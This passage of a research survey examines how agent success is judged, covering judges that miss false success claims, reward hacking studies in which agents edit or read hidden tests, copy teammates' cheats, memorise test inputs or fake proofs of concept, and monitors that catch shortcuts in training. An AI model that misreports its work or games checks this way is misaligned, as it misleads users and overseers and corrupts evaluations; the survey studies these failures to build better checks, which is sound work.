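In the telecoms domain, the simulated customer can independently verify the state of the system. This may discourage false claims, but Advani does not present it as the cause, because there was only one such domain and it produced only 15 false successes. The domains also differ in how reliable their tasks are. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, had to repair 6 of the original's 50 airline tasks and 12 of its 114 retail tasks because they were invalid, but none of its 114 telecoms tasks. If a task is invalid, the benchmark may fail an agent that did the job properly and count its truthful report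 as a false success.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 retail runs by another model. The experts disagreed with 11 of the benchmark's verdicts, and in eight of those cases the benchmark had marked a correct run as a failure. If the benchmark wrongly failed runs at the same rate in Advani's study, about 290 of the 895 retail failures there would be successes. This estimate is rough because different models produced the runs, but the true rate of false success in retail could be well below 47%.

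### What the judges missed

Advani had five models judge a sample of 295 runs. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, which Advani converted into a score for suspicion. The study measures the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick one false success and one real success at random. Then

AUROC = P(false success gets the higher score) + ½ P(the scores are equal).

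A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

The best result from any judge, under any of the instructions Advani tried, was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading runs without the agent's closing message. GPT-4o never got above 0.545. Checklists and instructions to go through the run turn by turn did not help much. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the benchmark's full task specification, including the expected actions, produced 0.632, so lacking a criterion was not the only reason the judge failed.

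Simple text classifiers based on the frequency of words and word pairs did better, scoring about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data. But Advani had trained them on thousands of runs that the benchmark's oracle had labelled. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. A company with reliable records of how past runs turned out could use such a classifier to decide which new runs people should review, but nobody has the labels to train one for a new kind of open-ended task.

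The classifiers may also have done well partly by recognising how the examples were selected, because Advani selected the false successes by their wording but not the real ones. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases barely changed the result, which makes this less of a worry.

The paper also reports that by flagging 10% of runs for review, a classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. Half of the classifier's flags are false alarms. The comparison of catch rates seems biased against the judge, because the reported rates imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At that 45% rate, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of false successes. The difference in AUROC is stronger evidence that the classifier performed better.

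Advani thinks the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted failure. Some of this difference is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but the gap remained when Advani removed explicit admissions. Hiding the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, so confident endings cannot explain most of its errors.

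Some judges may have lacked evidence. The paper's procedure for converting runs to text truncates each tool result to 300 characters. If the judges read that text, the truncation could have removed the line they needed.

A second test used AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated personal apps. The agents were old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and in 75.8% of the failed runs where the agent gave an explicit verdict, it falsely claimed success. The judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, sometimes with the task. They tended to treat a long list as a sign of completion, and their best AUROC was 0.54. Every run in this test had failed, so Advani was measuring whether judges could separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge would confidently reject every run and score 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether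 judges can recognise failure.

### When the evidence is in the record

A judge can do much better if the record contains the evidence and the judge knows what to look for. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a written procedure and a script that always follows it correctly, then introduced single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

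A fairly small model with 14 billion parameters judged the runs from only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four types, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often because the text it was given was identical. When the same model was given the full record and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

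The model's judgments depended on its instructions as well as on the record it saw. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than matching correct runs. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. Even the step-by-step judge usually missed invented promises in the reply. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. A smaller model flagged every correct run.

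The experiment planted its faults in a tidy environment and gave the judge the procedure. A hundred correct runs are also too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Because that rate is uncertain, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100% if 5% of real runs were faulty. Still, the experiment shows that Advani's ceiling does not apply to every transcript judge.

### When only users can show the result

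In Park and Choi's pilot with simulated users, even a perfect reading of the record would not show whether the agent had succeeded. The agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. After each change, a simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button inviting visitors to act, the page size, the number of steps and the length of the text.

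The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's claim. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. The judge had instructions to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions could put visitors off. The third kept a change only if measured sign-ups rose. Each method had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles across the three methods. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

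| Basis for keeping a change | Kept, out of 18 | Kept without a real gain | Real gains rejected | Highest sign-ups (average) | Final sign-ups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge's verdict | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called every change an improvement, although 56% were not. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 and the next three lowered them to 91. The early changes fixed obvious problems, such as unnecessary steps. Later ones, such as adding a customer's testimonial, sounded just as sensible but reduced sign-ups.

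All four of the judge's false acceptances were changes that reduced sign-ups. It approved one of them, a restyled page with a list of benefits, as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could work out the size of the page from the files, but it could not determine how much size mattered to these users. The zero in the last row is guaranteed by the method, which kept a change only if sign-ups rose.

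The control task used the same agent and judge but had five visible requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge kept every change that met more of the requirements and rejected all the others. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the judge saw shortened files and no list of changes, 17% of the changes it accepted brought no gain. Trusting the agent's claims still failed on this task. Half of the changes accepted that way brought no gain, though most of those were harmless additions.

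The contrast supports the idea that the judge needed information it could not get from the files. However, the pilot had only one judge and very few cycles. The headline figure of 44% is four changes out of nine. The judge accepted 63% of real gains and 40% of the other changes, but with 18 cycles the difference could easily be chance. Park and Choi had not fixed their research plan before starting, and they widened their definition of false progress to include losses as well as changes with no effect. Under the original definition, the rate of false progress would have been zero for all three methods.

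The simulator's formula also determined how often sensible-looking changes did harm, so the percentages would differ on another site. Park and Choi defend the general pattern by citing research on real website experiments, in which most ideas that experts found plausible did not improve the measured result.

### Judges that can look for themselves

The strongest objection to all this is that a judge can use evidence from outside the transcript. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use tools to collect missing evidence, such as the result of running code or the contents of a live web page, before giving a verdict.

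In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 runs of 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For most of the tasks, they restored the system to the state the agent had left it in, so that the judge could inspect it. They report F1, which combines precision with the share of real successes that the judge accepts. With tools, GPT-5-mini's score as a judge rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

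That is a large gain from the same models, but it doesn't solve the problem, since a judge that accepted everything would score 67 on an evenly split set of runs. A strong model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the text alone, more than GPT-5-mini did with tools.

If the success criterion is precise enough to write as code, a program may judge success better than a model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that read the exact state of an application matched human judgments on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that read the record and screenshots matched them on 95.

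Screenshots can still be good evidence, because they show the effects of the agent's actions and not only what the agent wrote. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks that writes its criteria before it receives the run, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. The table compares the judge's verdicts on task success with human verdicts.

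| Judge | False acceptance, first set (140 runs) | False rejection, first set | False acceptance, second set (106 runs) | False rejection, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| New judge | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The second set is probably the better guide, because the researchers developed their judge using the first. On the second set, the new judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The older judges used older models, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. When Rosset and colleagues gave them the new judge's model, they still accepted 26–28% of failures in the second set. The new judge's main weakness is that it rejects nearly a third of real successes, which could make an agent redo finished work.

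Checking the state of the world does not help if the check tests for the wrong thing. In one case that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the request to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the benchmark expected an unchanged database. Park and Choi's measurement had a similar flaw. When the agent removed the step that verified users' email addresses, sign-ups rose by 7, and the experiment counted this as a real gain. The judge had sensibly rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified accounts.

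### Mistakes that pass from the agent to the judge

A judge that is a different model from the agent can still make the same mistakes, because the agent wrote part of what the judge reads. Advani tested judges from several companies, and none did well. Using the same model for both roles doesn't prevent the judge from catching errors. In the robot experiments, a fresh copy of the model recognised most of Codex's false claims from the final images.

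Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared two judges that used the same model, to isolate the effect of what a judge sees. One read the transcript, and the other could inspect the resulting state of the system but not the transcript. The judges were checking whether agents had caused harm on a computer, rather than whether a task had succeeded.

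Of 127 confirmed harms, both judges caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. The transcript judge missed 40% of the harms, and the state judge missed 35% of those, so 14% (0.40 × 0.35) got past both. If their errors had been independent, about 9% would have. The judges' errors were correlated even though they used different kinds of evidence, but together they caught 109 harms, compared with 76 for the transcript judge alone.

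The extra coverage came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge raised 6 and the state judge 14. Two separate judges worked better than one judge given both kinds of evidence. On one set of tasks, the combined judge checked the system an average of 7.4 times, compared with 18.5 for the judge that had no transcript, and it missed more harms overall.

Setia and colleagues also varied the instructions but kept the agent's harmful action the same. When the instructions described the work as authorised, the transcript judge caught one of the six harms instead of four, while the state judge caught all six either way. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they are consistent with the idea that a misleading account can affect a judge that relies on it.

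### Where a second model can replace the oracle

On the support desk, the record contained nearly everything the judge needed, and clear instructions were enough for it to catch most faults. The customer-service judges probably had much of the evidence too, apart from any tool results that were cut short, so they failed mainly in how they weighed it. Better instructions and a stronger model may help with these tasks, but querying the database directly is safer when possible.

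With access to the files, the website judge could check requirements that were visible in the page, but the files could not show what users did. Although a more capable model might guess better what users like, somebody still has to measure what they do.

In many open-ended tasks, a judge can directly check only part of what success requires. A judge with access to a research run's code and results can confirm that the agent ran an experiment, but this doesn't establish that the agent's explanation is true. After a penetration test, a judge could repeat each successful attempt to gain access, but it would have nothing similar to check for weaknesses the agent missed. Searching for those would mean doing the open-ended task again.

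## Reward hacking when the check is weak

A wrong result can pass a weak check by accident, whereas in reward hacking the agent steers towards results that pass whether or not they are right.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a model to earn more reward. The proxy is the imperfect measure that people reward in place of what they really want. Let π stand for a policy, or way of behaving, and let *J* be the average reward it earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

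*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the score but makes the real result worse.

Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but its owner rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy is hackable because switching from those two rooms to the attic raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom fixes this, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

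The fix fails if the robot can vary its behaviour at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such policies are possible, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

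A pass-or-fail check is hackable in this sense even if it accepts only one wrong result. An agent that always submits that result scores 1 on the check but 0 on the actual task. If another agent is right nine times in ten and the check catches its mistakes, it scores 0.9 on both.

The condition shows only that hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it may never happen. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. By that standard, an agent that cheats on a few tasks but does better overall than its predecessor is not reward hacking. Agent benchmarks are usually stricter and count each run in which the agent cheats.

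### Borderline cases

A weak check may pass an honest error, which is a real attempt that fails. Suppose an agent builds a database program whose features work separately but not when one query combines them. If each test covers only one feature, all the tests pass. The agent may have written each feature just to pass its test, or it may have lacked the skill to design the whole program, and the code could look the same either way.

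Reward hacking differs from false success in that the agent exploits the check rather than misreporting the result. The agent that designed a games console and compared two different frames is a borderline case. It made its own test show a mismatch of zero and then reported success, but it did not get past the real grader.

A legitimate unexpected solution achieves the goal in a way its designers did not foresee. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) quotes a run in which Claude Opus 5 was making slow progress, so it looked in a leaked reference solution to see which method the designers had used, then set out to do the work itself. It did not copy the answer, but the benchmark counts any access to the leaked files as a hack.

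### Exploiting a check during a task

An agent can reward hack by exploiting a check while it works, without any change to the underlying model. Training can also reward a model for whatever a check accepts, which may make the model more likely to exploit that check in future.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report on the first setting, described models getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they seemed to know that users did not want them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR later measured a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending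 on how METR treated the cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes hacks easier to identify by altering the tests in coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. Agents had instructions to stop and report such faults, so any pass was a hack. With one expected answer changed per task, GPT-5 hacked 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench but 2.9% of tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems.

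These rates depended heavily on the set-up. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems whose tests contradicted each other, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench version. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for a human then reduced the SWE-bench rate to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Reward hacking persists in models newer than GPT-5 and o3. When Roth and colleagues ran ImpossibleBench on four models from 2026, each hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks. However, these tasks cannot be passed honestly, so the results provide little evidence of how agents behave when they can.

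In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents built models to predict values in a public test set, and the researchers then scored the models on hidden data. In one task, the data came from sources such as users or devices, and the same sources appeared in the training and test sets. An agent could look up a source's usual value instead of learning to predict it, which raised the public score but was useless for new sources. In a second task, some test examples were near-duplicates of training examples. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so the expected accuracy without cheating was only 50%.

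Across seven agents, model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips. In the standard condition, the instructions asked for the best public score and barely restricted how to get it, so some agents may have thought they were doing what the user wanted. But an explicit rule against shortcuts cut the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change.

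Six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned the method when they hacked, showing that they recognised the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models wrote out a rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.

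Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use a broader measure. Their 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification already requires. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. More search did not reliably close the gap. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size.

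One agent's supposed compiler had memorised the test inputs. Other programs had features that worked only in isolation, as in the database example. The gap includes both, as well as design failures that involved no cheating, so it is better evidence of how far visible tests overstate success than of how often agents cheat. This may also be why weaker models had larger gaps.

### Looking for the hidden grader

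Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench tests whether agents will use a grader they come across by accident. Roth and colleagues put the reference solution and hidden tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder the agent could open, and logged any access. The table shows the share of runs in which agents opened the solution or the tests, under increasingly specific warnings.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacks" | "Avoid leaks" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
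|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. Roth and colleagues regard the second condition as the most realistic, because designers can ask an agent not to cheat but rarely know which hack to forbid. The figures without a warning are harder to interpret. According to the paper, a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for, so an agent could have read the files without thinking it was breaking a rule.

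Agents opened the tests in 339 runs and the solution in 222. Some may have been looking more for the success criteria than for the answer. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 wrote that the tests had saved it from guessing what the task required. It disclosed its use of the tests in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, so that hack did not involve a false report.

### Copying a teammate's hack

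Agents that work together can also pick up hacks from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated if the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work.

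Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In another experiment, a model reviewed the submitted code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents may have taken the record as permission, but it also gave them a working method, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Changing only the label partly separates these explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so acceptance encouraged copying but was not necessary for it.

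After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. The effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

### When training rewards what the check accepts

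If a wrong result passes the check during training, the model is rewarded for producing it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimated how often this happens. It compared the correct repairs with those from 873 of the test-passing runs used to train one coding agent. In 19.4% of cases, the two repairs behaved differently on an input that the task described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of all the agent repairs to be wrong. The estimate depends on model reviewers because no person labelled the cases.

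Such errors do not always do much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Chuyifei Zhang trained three small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short programming problems, and chose the main analyses in advance. Each model trained on the same problems under two conditions. One rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per problem.

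In the main model, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the suspect programs they rewarded were wrong. But on new problems, training on the weak tests left the model only 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. All three models stayed within Zhang's preset 1.5-point margin. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong program before training, and the share of rewarded mistakes did not grow. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without training the models to make more. The result may not hold for larger models or for training beyond the 400 steps tested.

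Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, could measure the harm from a weak check exactly because answers in their task could also be checked perfectly. A program allowed or blocked an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model then had to explain the decision by citing the features that mattered, which the researchers could calculate. They trained the model with the exact check and with several flawed ones. A check's selection error is the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731.

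| Check used in training | Selection error | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 3.0% | 0.844 |
| Does not penalise citing extra features | 20.8% | 0.667 |
| Looks only at the stated decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

The check in the third row led to clear reward hacking. It gave the trained model a score of 0.940 while the model's true score fell. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when three were enough. The check in the last row made more selection errors but did less damage, because nearly every answer stated the right decision and got full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, the rewards were all the same, so the model had nothing to learn from.

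A flawed check can therefore be harmless if it still ranks better work above worse. Training against a language model as judge also did no harm in this experiment. The check that ignored extra features caused damage in all ten replication runs, though the size of the effect varied and it was clear in only seven. Because the model had 4 billion parameters and the task was narrow, the table is a guide to how checks fail, but not to how much harm they do elsewhere.

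*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a larger effect. The team trained a coding model to repair software, using tests as the reward. Late in training, the model still passed many tests, but increasingly by shortcuts such as finding an existing fix online. In a second run, the team added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious behaviour, and they updated it as new shortcuts appeared.

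Across three versions of SWE-bench, training with the monitor cut the average share of tasks passed with a shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6% and raised the share passed without one from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone looking only at test results would have preferred the model that took more shortcuts. But the same monitor both shaped the training and counted the shortcuts, so a task passed with a shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass.

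### Whether the weak check is to blame

An agent can exploit a check that accepts wrong work, but that does not explain why some agents do and others do not. The clearest evidence that the check itself affects behaviour comes from Vaid, who varied what agents knew about it. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. The tests were equally faulty in both cases, so knowing that they decided acceptance seems to have made the difference.

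The earlier *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) let agents play Wordle and two other puzzles with access to a file containing the solution and a bug in the game. In most cases, agents hacked more as the puzzles became harder. They did so even though these games have a clear winning condition, so agents may cheat even when they have a success signal. Agents on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench also hacked more on harder tasks, but half of their first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so many were not a last resort after long failure.

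Difficulty alone cannot explain reward hacking, since BaitBench's coin-flip task had the lowest rate of hacking even though no honest method could beat chance. However, the judges disagreed most about that task, and they counted reading the answers as a hack only if it affected the final solution. In SpecBench, difficulty is hard to separate from the weakness of the check, because each test has to cover far more code as the programs grow. The short tasks have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones have 54 for 45,600.

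Pressure to succeed had fairly little effect on reward hacking. In the puzzle study, telling agents that they would be replaced if they failed made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under higher stress. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 hacked more than 85% of the short problems whether or not the instructions told them to pass all the tests. Letting agents try again after a failure raised the average hacking rate on the SWE-bench version from 33% to 38%. Letting GPT-5 and o3 ask for a human had a much larger effect, which suggests that having an acceptable way to fail matters more than high stakes.

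Models differ widely in how often they hack, but their ranking depends on the kind of hack. Roth and colleagues ran four models on both Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and ImpossibleBench. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the first benchmark and least often on the second. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four hacked more than 2% of the time. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely hack elsewhere. Training may explain some of the differences, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

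*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that unprompted hacking was about ten times as common on open-ended research tasks (30.5%) as on task-specific ones (2.9%), although the two groups differed in more than the strength of their checks. In open-ended work, the only check may be a person reading the result, and an agent might satisfy that person with a proof of concept that does not work or a paper with invented results.

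The evidence indicates that a weak check makes reward hacking possible, and that an agent is more likely to do it when it knows the check decides whether its work is accepted. How often it does so also depends on the difficulty of the task, the instructions and the model.

### What stronger checks achieved

The simplest defence is to limit access to the check. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' normal performance. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests, but it could not stop agents from writing code that recognised the tests.

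In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the grader into a separate environment, then used GPT-5.6-luna both to look for ways to cheat the grader and to repair it. They accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed. Stronger models then tested the repaired grader on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the success rate per attempt.

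| Model | Cheating, before | Cheating, after | Honest work, before | Honest work, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% |

The researchers had asked the models to cheat, so these figures measure how easy the checks were to fool, not how often agents would try. The repairs made cheating much harder with little loss of honest work. They were less effective against an attacker that could read the grader's code. With that access, Claude Opus 5 still cheated successfully 63.1% of the time, down from 99.3% before the repairs.

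A check that resists one model may not resist a more capable one. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong repairs that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For 22.4% of the tasks, the model found a passing repair that behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for an average of 57.8% of the tasks. Not every difference is a mistake, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the difference affected an input described in the task in only 21.8% of tasks.

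Strengthening a check can also make it reject good work. The correct repair failed 61.9% of the extra tests that a model wrote to block these wrong repairs. Rajan therefore kept a new test only if the correct repair passed it and the wrong one failed it. On the training data of the coding agent described above, this method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong repairs. It requires a known correct repair, and open-ended tasks have no equivalent.

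## Finding software vulnerabilities: crashes, proofs of concept and human triage

An agent that looks for security flaws can often check its work better than agents on other open-ended tasks, because it can run the program and see whether a suspected flaw occurs. But the people who receive its report also need to know whether the program is behaving as its developers intended, whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and how much harm it could do.

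### Four questions about a reported flaw

| Question | What can answer it | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does it occur? | Running the program on a proof of concept | A flaw that is real but hard to trigger |
| Is it a bug? | Documentation, a specification or the maintainers | Intentions that nobody wrote down |
| Can an attacker use it? | A demonstration on a realistic installation | Installations that people set up differently |
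| How serious is it? | People who know how the software is used | Uses they don't know about |

A machine can often determine whether a flaw occurs, but judging how serious it is requires knowing how people install and use the software. An agent reading the code may not know this.

The network services company Cloudflare tried Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model reasoned better when asked separately whether code was buggy and whether an attacker could reach the bug from outside. Agents address the second question in its own stage by tracing whether outside input reaches a confirmed flaw. Cloudflare considers this stage the most important.

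Even a report of a real and serious flaw may be useless to the people who receive it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points out that someone may have already found the flaw, which becomes more likely the longer the report waits.

### What a crash can settle

A program can keep running after a memory error with no visible sign of it. A memory sanitizer adds checks that make the program crash when such an error happens. The crash shows that the flaw occurs and, as an implicit oracle, provides strong but not conclusive evidence that it is a bug.

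A crash is only weak evidence that an attacker could exploit the bug. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why an expert still has to check. The test that caused the crash may have run with privileges that no attacker would have, or other protections in the system may block an attack. Some memory errors, such as reading a single byte too many, are also hard to exploit on their own.

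A sanitizer also helps only if somebody runs the code. Cloudflare saw more false positives in projects written in languages that permit memory errors, such as C and C++. A model reading such code can suspect more kinds of error, and Cloudflare found that models asked to find bugs will report some even when the code has none.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Access-control flaws let people see or change things they have no right to. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define them by comparing two decisions about each request *q* that a web application receives. *P*(*q*) is what the intended policy would decide, and *P*_impl(*q*) is what the code decides. The flaws are the requests for which

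*P*(*q*) = deny and *P*_impl(*q*) = allow.

An agent can find out what the code allows by sending a request. Finding out what the policy allows is harder, because the policy is rarely documented and the code is often its only real specification. Suppose a hospital's records system lets any doctor open any patient's file. The hospital may want this for emergencies, or it may be a serious breach of privacy. The program does the same thing in both cases, so there is no crash for a sanitizer to catch.

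One such flaw in Apache InLong, a data-processing system, went unnoticed for more than three years before a model's fix for a different flaw happened to remove it too.

Checking becomes much easier once somebody has settled the policy. Liu and colleagues collected 46 known access-control flaws and paired each with one program that tests whether the forbidden request still succeeds and another that tests whether legitimate use still works. These programs give an agent repairing one of the flaws a good partial oracle, but an agent looking for new flaws has to guess the policy first.

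### Why agents produce proofs that do not work

An agent may fake a proof of concept, so requiring one with every report is not a complete check, even for flaws that the agent can demonstrate. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 192 bug reports, half of them true and half false, and asked for either a working proof or a statement that none was possible. Claude Code claimed to have a proof for 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex for 82.

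Even when the reported bug was real, about half of the proofs of concept were invalid. Some were separate programs that imitated the bug without running the real software. Others depended on internal functions or unrealistic settings, or stopped with an unrelated error. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards outputs that look successful, which is similar to the training explanation for overclaiming, but they did not test where the bias comes from.

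Their system, ANYPoC, divides the work between agents with separate contexts:

1. An analyser reads the report and the code, and rejects reports that get the facts wrong. In one case it rejected a claim about the Rust programming language because the rule in question had changed between versions of the documentation.
2. A generator writes a proof and runs it until it triggers the bug, then runs it again and saves the output. It may give up at any point.
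3. A checker receives the proof and the saved output but not the generator's reasoning. It decides what signal would show the bug, runs the proof in a fresh workspace, and trusts its own result over the generator's. It also rejects proofs that no real user or attacker could reproduce.

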